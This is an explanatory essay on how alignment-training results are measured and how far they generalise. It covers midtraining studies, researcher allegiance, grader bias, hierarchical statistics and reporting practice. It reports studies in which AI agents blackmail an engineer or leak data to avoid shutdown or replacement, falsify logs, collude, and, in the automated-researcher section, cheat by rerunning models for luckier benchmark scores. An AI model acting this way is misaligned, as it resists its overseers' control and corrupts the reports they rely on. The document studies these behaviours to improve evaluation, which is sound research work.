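| **Documents about aligned AI** | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million late in training | About 340 million tokens, late in training |
| **Later training** | Example conversations and preference data, including safety data | Example solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning |
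| **Tests** | The team's two-option questions | The same questions, seven chat evaluations and two families of agent evaluations |
| **Training runs per condition** | 1 | 1 |

On the original questions, as expected, the model that had read about aligned AI did best of the three and the one that had read about misaligned AI did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. All three models also scored much higher than the small models had, so there was less room for a difference.

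On five of the seven chat evaluations, however, the "aligned" and "misaligned" models scored about the same. The aligned model did better on a blackmail scenario, while the misaligned model did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In the agent evaluations, the aligned model did best on tests of collusion with other agents and log falsification, and worst on one that involved checking long documents. The three models' average scores across all the agent evaluations did not differ significantly.

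Anyone who looked only at the chat evaluations, and compared only the aligned model with the baseline, would have found seven gains or ties and no losses. But the third model's documents about AI systems behaving badly helped about as much, so the content of the good examples can't be the reason. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. The helpfulness-rewarded control in the June study serves a similar purpose, but there the gains disappeared when the team changed the reward.

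### Why the two teams' results differed

OpenAI's model differed from Tice and colleagues' in several ways at once. It was more capable, reasoned before answering, and had extensive reinforcement learning after midtraining, which seems to have removed much of the effect. Neither team repeated its training with new seeds. Tice and colleagues explain that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours of time on a top-end graphics processor, and their error bars measure variation across eight prompt wordings rather than across training runs. Some of the differences between OpenAI's three models could therefore be due to chance.

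The most useful comparison, though, is within the OpenAI study, where the same three models separated cleanly on the original questions but not consistently on the other evaluations. A different model or different later training can't explain that, because neither changed between the tests.

The distance between the test and the training documents did change, as did the format and the people who built the test. The textbook questions help a little to separate these factors. They have the same builders and format as the article questions but are slightly further from the documents, and OpenAI's gap was smaller on them. So distance probably explains part of the difference. It is unclear whether it also matters who built the test. To find out, someone other than the original team would have to write new questions close to the documents.

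The second team was not hostile, either. It thanks one of the original study's authors for comments and says it remains excited about the general approach. Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the training companies use in production.

Akshay Jagadeesh, the lead author of the June study, also co-wrote the March post, and the two studies used versions of several of the same evaluations, including Model Spec compliance, scheming and impossible coding tasks. The March post found no consistent benefit from midtraining on these evaluations. This gives the June result some support, because a suite on which every alignment-themed intervention appears to work would be worthless. A skeptic could answer that the March post tested another group's method, while the June study tested the company's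 own. There is no sign that the March team designed its evaluations to make midtraining fail, but it had less reason to keep adjusting the documents until they worked than it would have had with its own method.

A third team, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the answer can depend on whether an evaluation measures what a model says or what it does. They had models choose ships for trading runs, either by following a fictional charter or by maximizing profit. A model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples where both principles gave the same answer, followed the charter in 90% of the cases where they conflicted. When the team replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%.

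In conversation, however, the two models were nearly indistinguishable. Both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, so a team that tested either model by asking about its principles would have reported complete success.

### When the training resembles the test

Anthropic's blackmail test shows the same problem within one company. In the test, an AI agent about to be shut down finds evidence of an engineer's affair and could use it to blackmail the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it by averaging results over three *honeypots* (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

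They first trained the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which it resists the temptation. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists and explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
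| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on the honeypots, but they differed on a broader automated assessment that the researchers had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the lookalike scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on that assessment, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall result of the models they compared. They warn that training on data close to the test is risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

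Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Its training included such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the scenarios.

Anthropic built everything here, so the difference can't come from who wrote the tests. The broader assessment was informative because it did not resemble the training, but it was still Anthropic's own. Claude also wrote the advice conversations and revised its answers to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the honeypot rate was 19% instead of about 1%. If the constitution overlooks a problem, an assessment by people who share its outlook could easily miss it too.

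An assessment also stays separate from training only if nobody uses it to choose the training data. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of the datasets was one of the most important parts of their work. They used honeypot scores to guide much of that search, so the winning dataset's honeypot score is probably somewhat inflated.

### What happens when different teams design the test

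Psychologists have measured how much results depend on who designs a study. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes to 15 research teams, with up to 13 teams working on each. The teams designed their materials without seeing one another's work or knowing the original studies' results. The organizers then randomly assigned each of more than 15,000 participants to one team's version of a study. They registered the analysis in advance and committed to publishing every result.

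For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the most consistent results, the estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The combined data supported two of the five hypotheses.

The teams got different answers because they made different reasonable choices. Landy and colleagues found that the teams' skill explained practically none of the variation. A researcher's beliefs can also influence such choices. Psychologists who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it depends on reasoning tend to use complicated ones that call for reflection.

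Something similar may have happened within the June study. On one evaluation of impossible coding tasks, the treated model scored 21.8 points above the baseline on items that neither refused. On the impossible coding tasks in the team's test of whether a monitor can detect misconduct, the two models misbehaved about equally often, in 49.7% and 47.3% of cases. The tasks or the scoring must have differed, but Jagadeesh and colleagues do not explain how. A team that had run only one of the two evaluations would have reported either a large gain or almost none.

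The variety of designers behind a suite of 53 evaluations is fairly encouraging. Ten honesty tests by ten groups provide more evidence about honesty than ten equally well-made tests by one group.

### Researchers who believe in their own treatment

The teams in Landy's experiment did not know the original results and had no treatment of their own to promote, whereas developers who test their own training method usually have an interest in promoting it. The closest parallel is probably in psychotherapy, where the inventor of a therapy often runs the trial and therapists necessarily know which treatment they are giving. Researchers call an investigator's attachment to a therapy *allegiance*.

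*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses by whether they showed signs of allegiance to the therapy, such as an author who had developed it. The odds ratio in favor of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in the trials with allegiance (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). At that ratio, an odds ratio of 1.5 in trials by neutral researchers would correspond to about 2.0 in trials by the therapy's supporters.

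The factor was 2.39 when the therapy's developer had also trained or supervised the therapists. This estimate comes from only six meta-analyses, and its interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99, so the true factor could be modest or very large. For cognitive behavioral therapy, the most studied kind, there was little sign of any effect (1.07).

Checking whether therapists deliver the treatment as intended is a plausible remedy, but its benefit is not established. The factor was 0.99 in trials that checked and 1.54 in trials that did not. The two intervals overlap a lot, and a direct comparison that treats the estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.17.

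*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, an overview by Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results across 30 meta-analyses. The size of the correlation depended on whether the reviewers themselves favored the idea that allegiance causes bias, so allegiance apparently affects research on allegiance too.

None of this proves that allegiance inflates results. Researchers may become attached to a treatment because it works, in which case their better results are correct. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues take up this objection in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* It applies equally to AI, where a team that has seen early signs of success will believe in its method and may be right.

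The size of the effect in psychotherapy doesn't carry over to language models, because a therapist's enthusiasm can help a patient directly, but a researcher's enthusiasm can't directly raise a model's score on a coding test. Allegiance would have to work through the researchers' decisions, such as which evaluations to build or drop, how long to tune the new method, and how hard to look for a bug when a result is disappointing. Extra tuning of the new method is less of a worry than usual in the June study, because the baseline used OpenAI's standard training data, which the company has strong reasons to make good.

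### Graders that favor their relatives

Teams increasingly use language models both to write training data and to grade the trained model's answers. *Preference leakage* is the bias that arises when the grader is related to the model that wrote the data. The two may be the same model, one may have learned from the other's output, or they may belong to the same family. A model trained on such data picks up the structure, tone and emphasis typical of the model that wrote it, and a related grader may score answers with those traits higher whether or not they are better.

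The design of the June study removes the simplest form of this problem. Suppose an OpenAI grader gives every OpenAI model 3 extra points. The treated model and the baseline both come from OpenAI and share a starting point, so both get the 3 points and the gain doesn't change. The same grader could badly distort a comparison between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's.

Comparing against the baseline can't remove a grader's bias toward something that only the treated model learned. During training, a grader rewarded responses for meeting the trait criteria. If it gave too much credit for, say, openly listing one's assumptions, the treated model would have learned to do that more often. Any related model grading the 53 evaluations would probably share the bias and reward the same behavior again. As with other shared grader errors, adding more items wouldn't remove this bias, and neither would adding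 more training runs.

The risk varies a great deal between evaluations. It is lowest on impossible coding tasks, where a program can run the tests. It is low on two-option questions like those of Tice and colleagues, because the score depends only on which option the model picks. They also had Claude write the questions and six models from other families write the documents. The risk is higher for open-ended advice, including on HealthBench, where a language model grades responses against the physicians' criteria. For those evaluations, the June paper's most useful missing detail is whether the model that set the rewards was related to the graders. Regrading a sample of responses with another company's model would show how much such a relationship matters, although different companies' models can share some preferences.

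### Why developers build their own tests anyway

Developers' own evaluations count as well as outsiders', because developers often know about failures before anyone else. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic assessed the Claude 4 models during training, it found blackmail and several other problems, including greater susceptibility to jailbreaks. No public benchmark would have covered exactly the problems this model family had.

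Companies also have material that outsiders lack. For one of its deception tests, OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for points at which a model reliably deceives the user when it regenerates the next reply. Another model then checks the new reply's reasoning for deception. The test is independent only in that users wrote the items, since OpenAI selected them and a model did the grading. It is probably still a better guide to how ChatGPT deceives people than a scenario invented by a neutral party.

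Outside benchmarks also become less reliable after they are published, because later models may be trained on text that describes their scenarios. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older models, which had finished their general training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A private test that a company wrote last month doesn't have this problem.

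Sometimes no suitable benchmark exists. Tice and colleagues wanted to study deception and power-seeking, but their small models could not handle the long tasks and tools that realistic tests require, so they sensibly used two-option questions instead. They called these questions simplistic. They also released their data and models, which let OpenAI find out where the effect stopped.

This defense works best for the choice of what to test. Knowing which failures matter is a good reason for a developer to specify the behavior, but not to also write every item, pick the grader and decide which results to report. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis, recommends a comparable division of work in psychotherapy trials, with supporters of each therapy planning and supervising their own side's treatment. It treats allegiance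 as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not an attempt to skew results.

For alignment training, a developer could describe the failures it cares about and let another group write new test items, graded by a model from a different family. To measure the gain, that group would need both the newly trained model and the baseline, an otherwise identical model without the new training. Companies often let outsiders test a finished product, but they seldom release the baseline.

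## Predicting results on evaluations nobody has run

Suppose an outside group wrote a new alignment evaluation and ran it on the OpenAI team's treated model and its baseline. If the training improves aligned behavior in general, the treated model should probably score higher. The 53 existing results support that prediction only if the new evaluation resembles them in the ways that affect the gain.

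### A sample from a population nobody has listed

The 53 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues used are ones that someone thought of, had the time to build and found a way to grade. They are not a random sample, and nobody has a list of all alignment evaluations to sample from. A margin of error therefore lacks the justification it has in a poll, where the pollster draws names at random from a list of voters.

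The selection of evaluations probably leaves gaps. A month of unsupervised work is harder to simulate and score than a short conversation, and there are no evaluations for misbehavior that nobody has noticed yet.

It is also unclear which evaluations belong on the list. The list could contain every published benchmark, every test that a competent researcher might write, or every situation in which people will use the model, and the average gain could differ between these lists. New evaluations can easily produce different results, as they did when OpenAI retested midtraining on documents about aligned AI.

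### An old argument about nouns and verbs

Psychologists have argued about this kind of generalization for decades. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would compare people's reactions to, say, 20 nouns and 20 verbs, using a statistical test that accounted for the choice of people but not the choice of words. Such a test treats the words as *fixed*, as if the study were about only those 40. If the chosen verbs are unusually difficult, testing more people makes the researchers more confident of a difference that other words might not show.

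*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares two possible titles for a brain imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. An analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first title, though most researchers would choose the second. Similarly, an analysis that treats the evaluations as fixed can support "the model improved on 44 of these 53 evaluations" but not "the training broadly improves alignment".

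Wike and Church replied to Clark in 1976 that experimenters rarely draw their words at random, so a formula for random samples can't guarantee that a result will generalize. They preferred repeating the study with new words. Their objection is fair, and it applies to AI evaluations too. It should lower our confidence that a result will generalize, but it doesn't justify going back to error bars that ignore the choice of words.

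The choice of evaluations could have favored one model even though both were run on the same 53. Using the same evaluations cancels out differences in difficulty but not differences in how much the training helps, which determine what to expect from a new evaluation.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni broadened Clark's argument in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random sample, but seldom do the same for the tasks, materials or research sites they also want to generalize over. Yarkoni argues that this omission can greatly increase false positives and lead researchers to make broad claims that have little to do with the quantities they estimated.

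One reply, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), objects that nobody can define the set of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, and that a concept is more than its measurements. It points to the established alternatives of looking for evidence that confirms a general claim or trying to refute the claim.

That reply applies fairly well to alignment, since honesty is more than the average score on all possible honesty tests. A researcher can treat "this training makes models more honest" as a theory and look for the test most likely to prove it wrong. But a developer who wants to predict how the method will do on the next evaluation still needs a numerical estimate, and the spread of past gains is the natural starting point.

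### Two intervals from the same 53 gains

A *random-effects model* treats the true gain as something that varies from one evaluation to another:

measured gain = μ + d + e

Here μ is the average true gain over the population of evaluations, d is the difference between this evaluation's true gain and that average, and e is measurement error. Standard inverse-variance weighting assumes that d is zero for every evaluation. A random-effects model estimates how large d typically is.

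If the n measured gains have standard deviation s, there are two different intervals to calculate, each with a multiplier t of about 2:

- **Confidence interval for the average gain:** mean ± t × s/√n
- **Prediction interval for the gain on one new evaluation:** mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The OpenAI paper does not list all 53 gains, but its summary figures let us roughly estimate their spread. If the gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 9.1 points and 83% of them are positive, zero lies about 0.95 standard deviations below the mean, which makes the standard deviation about 9.5 points. The confidence interval for the average gain then runs from about 6.5 to 11.7 points, while the prediction interval for a new evaluation runs from about −10 to 28.

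The average gain could be clearly positive while the result of the next evaluation remained very uncertain. More evaluations would make the estimate of the average more precise but would hardly reduce this uncertainty. With 1,000 evaluations and the same spread, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to between 8.5 and 9.7 points, but the prediction interval for a new evaluation would still run from about −10 to 28. A new evaluation would have about a 17% chance of showing a decline and a 7% chance of showing a decline of more than 5 points.

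Some of this spread is measurement noise, which makes the gains look more varied than they are. Removing it changes the prediction less than one might expect:

| Typical standard error of one gain | Standard deviation of true gains | Prediction interval for a new true gain | Evaluations with a true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.5 | −10 to 28 | 83% |
| 3.2 points | 8.9 | −9 to 27 | 85% |
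| 6 points | 7.4 | −6 to 24 | 89% |

The calculation also assumes that the gains are independent. If they are correlated enough that the effective number of evaluations is well below 53, the confidence interval is too narrow. A lucky training run could also have raised all the gains by a similar amount, which couldn't be detected from their spread.

The bell curve is doubtful too. The same reconstruction gives very different results for the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic and the other 37:

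| | Mean gain | Wins | Implied standard deviation | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real user traffic** | 3.6 | 14 of 16 | 3.1 | −3 to 10 |
| **Other evaluations** | 11.5 | 30 of 37 | 13.0 | −15 to 38 |

Together, these two groups would have a standard deviation of about 11.6 points, not 9.5, so all of these figures are imprecise. They still suggest that the prediction should depend on the kind of evaluation. For a new test drawn from ordinary conversations, a small gain is a much better guess than 9.1 points.

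### Grouping evaluations into families

A *hierarchical model* accounts for such groups by splitting d into a part shared by a family of evaluations, such as those about deception, and a part specific to each evaluation.

Suppose the 53 evaluations belong to eight equally large families, with a standard deviation of 6 points between family averages and 7.4 points within each family. The overall standard deviation is still about 9.5 points, but the confidence interval for the average gain now runs from 3.5 to 14.7 points instead of 6.5 to 11.7. It is wider because a claim about alignment in general now rests largely on eight families, however many evaluations each contains.

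The model also improves the estimate for each family by *partial pooling*, which moves the family's average toward the overall average. The fewer evaluations a family has, the further its average moves. In this example, a family with an average gain of 20 points would get an estimate of about 15 if it had two evaluations and about 19 if it had ten.

The UK AI Security Institute has released software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on scores, rather than gains, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The model's estimated accuracy was 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions.

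Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, mostly because there were five times as many reasoning questions, and the usual standard error would be only about half a point. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both domains' intervals. That interval better reflects what we can infer about overall ability from two such different results.

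HiBayES is a Bayesian method, so researchers must specify a *prior*, a distribution of the values they consider plausible before seeing the data. With only two domains, the prior strongly affects the results. In this example, it gives only a 5% chance that the standard deviation between domains exceeds about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the estimates for coding and reasoning are 1.8 apart on that scale. If researchers kept this prior, a prediction for a third domain could therefore be badly overconfident. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the general worry about priors by saying that researchers state them openly, so others can criticize them.

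A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased performance estimates in both test cases. Resampling whole groups of results avoided that mistake, but its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those from hierarchical models. The follow-up also notes that hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

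### Predicting a family from the others

Researchers can check their predictions without collecting new data. In a *leave-one-family-out check*, they set aside one family of evaluations, predict its average gain from the rest, and compare the prediction with the actual result.

The 13 non-trait evaluations in the OpenAI team's refusal check provide enough figures to try this. They fall fairly naturally into three groups:

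| Family left out | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Health and mental health** (5 evaluations) | 5.4 points | 7.3 points |
| **Deception and scheming** (4) | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| **Other behavior**, such as cheating on code and asking needless questions (4) | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Someone who had not run the evaluations of deception and scheming would have predicted nearly four times the actual gain. Most of the actual gain came from one evaluation, of deceptive tool use. Grouping the evaluations differently would change the errors, and three families are too few to estimate the typical error reliably. Still, the check shows that a good average on other evaluations can be a poor guide to the behavior someone cares about most.

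Real user traffic is another example. The other 37 evaluations would have predicted about three times the actual gain.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a less demanding check. Their correlation analysis left out one evaluation at a time, so closely related evaluations could stay in the data. They also predicted differences between existing models rather than the gains from a particular kind of training.

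### Removing a subject from the training data

The OpenAI team's strongest evidence of generalization comes from changing the training data, and it does not depend on treating the evaluations as a random sample. The health-only model was trained the same way as the baseline, except that 5% of its training used health conversations with rewards for beneficial behavior.

Its 17 wins out of 19, with a mean gain of 11.3 points, included 14 statistically significant improvements. There was also one significant regression. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the 17 as non-health evaluations. (They also mention gains on medical safety criteria, without making clear whether those tests are among the 19.)

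They also ran the opposite test, training a model on trait conversations that left out health and science. They report that its gains on the health and mental health evaluations were similar to those of the main treated model, which had improved on nine of the ten, seven of them significantly.

These two runs are good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the treated model improved on each subject because it had practiced good behavior in that subject. Health conversations alone were apparently enough to reduce cheating on code. That conclusion would hold even if the team had picked the coding evaluation deliberately, because it requires only that the effect can carry over from health to code. But such an experiment can't be used to estimate the probability of a gain on the next evaluation.

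Removing a subject also leaves other kinds of overlap:

| What the training and an evaluation can share | What the team did about it |
|---|---|
| **Subject** | Removed health and science in one run and everything except health in another |
| **Format** | Tested conversation-trained models on coding and tool use |
| **Trait** | Reported no run that left out a trait |
| **Preferences of the grader** | Reported no run with a different grader for the trait reward |

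The traits that training and evaluation share matter most. Training on health conversations can reward the model for retracting an invented citation, and a deception evaluation can test much the same habit in another setting. Improvement on that evaluation would then show that honesty transfers between subjects, which is valuable, but it wouldn't show that training in honesty improves unrelated behavior such as accepting shutdown.

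The team's "held-out" trait evaluation used new conversations, but all seven of its traits were among the fifteen used in training, so it does not show whether gains extend to untrained traits. A stronger test would be to remove every conversation about truthfulness, train on the other traits, and check whether honesty scores still rose. Repeating this for other traits would show which ones support one another.

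Transfer can also be partial. The team did not specifically train the main model to behave well when using tools, yet its rate of misaligned behavior in a test of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. More frequent refusals may explain part of the drop.

### Good behavior in the wrong context

Training on good behavior can also make a model worse elsewhere. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models on advice that was appropriate in its original setting. One dataset encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, and another recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models about situations where the same habit would be wrong, such as those involving an app's private user data or the fair treatment of men and women at work.

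Training on animal breeding raised the models' rates of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality from between 0.6% and 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. In the privacy experiment, the rates rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. A third experiment, on physical safety, had smaller effects on two of the models, which had already given many unsafe answers before training.

General evaluations barely registered the problem. The results for Llama-3-8B, trained on the animal breeding data, show why this matters for prediction:

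| Evaluation | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender equality** | 3.4% | 51.1% |
| **Privacy** | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| **Physical safety** | 20.9% | 11.7% |
| **General misalignment questions** | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| **XSTest, harmless requests that look unsafe** | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **WildJailbreak, harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks** | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Someone who had run only the last five evaluations would have found an average improvement of 0.4 points. The random-effects formula would have given a prediction interval of about −16 to +17 points for a sixth evaluation. The actual result on the sixth, gender equality, was a decline of 47.7 points.

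The formula failed because the gender equality evaluation was not a random draw from the same population. Bakman and colleagues built it to catch this side effect, so their results show that such failures can happen but not how often. But they also found the effect with Dolly, an existing dataset not designed for this purpose.

Adding good examples from the affected subject reliably solved the problem, but that requires knowing which subject is affected. General safety examples did not reliably solve it, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one.

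A team testing a new training method could therefore identify situations where each behavior it rewards would be inappropriate and write evaluations for them. For example, one trait the OpenAI team trained for is patience that keeps future options open, which is sensible when planning a career but could be dangerous in a medical emergency. None of the published results suggests that the treated model makes this mistake, but an average over general evaluations might not reveal it.

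### Predicting which values move together

It would help to know in advance which behaviors a method is likely to change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They compared two training methods and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. For improvements, their measure equaled headroom closed.

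They then looked for information available before the value training that could have predicted these changes. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the base model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45 with the actual changes. One of these methods takes the difference between the activity associated with responses that support a value and the activity associated with responses that oppose it. This difference gives a direction for each value, and two values count as similar if their directions are close.

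That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. No measure of similarity could account for all of the rest, because training on one value can help a second more than training on the second helps the first. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits the correlation to about 0.89, so predictions could still improve a lot.

Hierarchical models often have to group evaluations by what their names suggest they measure, and the failure of written descriptions suggests that these groupings may be unreliable. Scores on two evaluations labeled "honesty" may change differently under the same training, while scores on evaluations with unrelated labels may rise together. Researchers could instead group evaluations into families using the evaluated model's internal activity, then use leave-one-family-out predictions to check whether those families work better than ones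 based on names.

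## Reporting practices and the claims each one supports

The model, method and general claims call for different reporting practices. When a claim rests on many evaluations, the main practices contribute roughly as follows:

| Practice | Model claim | Method claim | General claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table of every evaluation with baseline, gain and interval** | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
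| **Paired item-level data** | Helps | Adds little | Adds little |
| **Compute-matched baseline** | Adds little | Necessary | Necessary |
| **Repeated training runs** | Adds little | Necessary | Necessary |
| **Suite and analysis fixed before the results** | Helps | Helps | Necessary |
| **Families of evaluations held out from development** | Adds little | Adds little | Necessary |
| **Evaluations by outsiders** | Helps | Helps | Helps most |
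| **Prediction interval beside the mean** | Adds little | Adds little | Necessary for a numerical forecast |

### Showing that one model beats another

The most useful thing a team can publish is a table with a row for every evaluation, including those where the new model did worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues do this for four tests of capability and instruction following. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, they report a baseline of 0.234 and a gain of 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.4. The same columns for all 53 alignment evaluations would take a page or two. Readers could then identify the three significant regressions, find the median gain and calculate how many true improvements the results support.

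Publishing both models' scores on every item would let readers check the intervals, find items that appear in several evaluations, and see how the results change when they exclude refusals. This isn't strictly necessary, because the team can calculate paired intervals and include them in the table.

Software has made this analysis easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library that turns a table of item scores into a paired comparison with a confidence interval and a correction for multiple tests. Its analysis of a public ranking of nine models on the knowledge test MMLU showed that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant after correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes another package, which automatically widens its intervals to account for the number of comparisons.

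A team can also use item-level data to decide whether to add new questions or collect more responses to existing ones. NIST, the US standards agency, compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the set about reading simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so adding new questions would help more. On the set about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on the same question, which makes repeated responses more valuable.

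A team should also state which tests it included in its correction for multiple testing, since adding or removing evaluations can change which results are significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) lists the main tests included in its false discovery correction, labels the others exploratory and gives their uncorrected p-values. This division is most convincing when researchers make it before seeing the results.

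Repeated training isn't necessary when a report makes claims only about one trained model. A company deciding whether to release a finished model needs to know how that model behaves, and its users won't interact with models trained from other seeds.

### Showing that the method works

Error bars in alignment papers can look alike and mean quite different things:

| Study | What the error bars cover | What they help establish |
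|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trait training | Test samples | This model beats that one |
| Alignment pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | Eight prompt wordings | This model beats that one |
| Model Spec midtraining, varying the amount of data | Evaluations, with one training seed | One model's average over similar tests |
| Model Spec midtraining, main experiments | Four training seeds | The method works |

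The last two rows come from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents explaining the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them on example conversations. In the main test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The average misbehavior rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

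Li and colleagues ran this experiment with four training seeds, and their error bars extend one standard error on each side. With only four runs, bars of that length contain the true average about 61% of the time. A 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors on each side, so it would be about three times as long as the bars shown.

Four runs are enough for some of these differences. If results vary equally across seeds in both arms, a difference is significant when it exceeds about 1.7 times the run-to-run standard deviation. The 43-point advantage over fine-tuning alone on Qwen2.5-32B would be significant even with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the 7-point advantage on Qwen3-32B would be significant only with a standard deviation of about 4 points or less.

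In a follow-up experiment, the team varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, using one seed. Models trained on the documents did better at every amount, so the direction of the effect is fairly credible. The estimate that Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data after this training is much less certain, because it depends on where two single-seed curves reach the same height. Using one seed for the follow-up seems a sensible way to divide a budget, and the captions make clear which results rest on one seed.

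A method claim also needs the right baseline. In a separate experiment, the OpenAI team fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on the alignment questions fell by 0.46 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 for the trait-trained model. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the trait reward, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to corrupt. The comparison therefore needs a compute-matched baseline, since repeating the same two runs would not rule out that explanation.

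### Showing that the improvement is general

A claim about evaluations nobody has run needs support from at least some tests that did not influence training. The simplest safeguard is to write a dated list of the evaluations, the main summary figure and the exclusion rules before seeing the results. If a team adds evaluations later, it should say when. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note clarifying which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

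Teams that claim their gains generalize to new kinds of evaluation should hold out whole families of evaluations, because a few reserved questions from a familiar evaluation share its format and usually its grader. Evaluations by outsiders also help most with this claim.

### A search through hundreds of training methods

Anthropic's automated-researcher study, published in August 2026, is a good case for applying these standards because its practices are mixed and openly reported. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw its score on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of headroom closed.

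| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Headroom closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

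These figures from Chen and colleagues are the least trustworthy evidence in the study because they are the scores that the agents were trying to raise. Chen and colleagues concede that the top score among roughly 150 methods is biased upward. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 methods, and in 26 of these the agents exploited noise by rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

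The team required each agent to write a description of its method before training, which the system then froze. This stopped agents from inventing a rationale after seeing the score, but it did not limit how many methods they tried.

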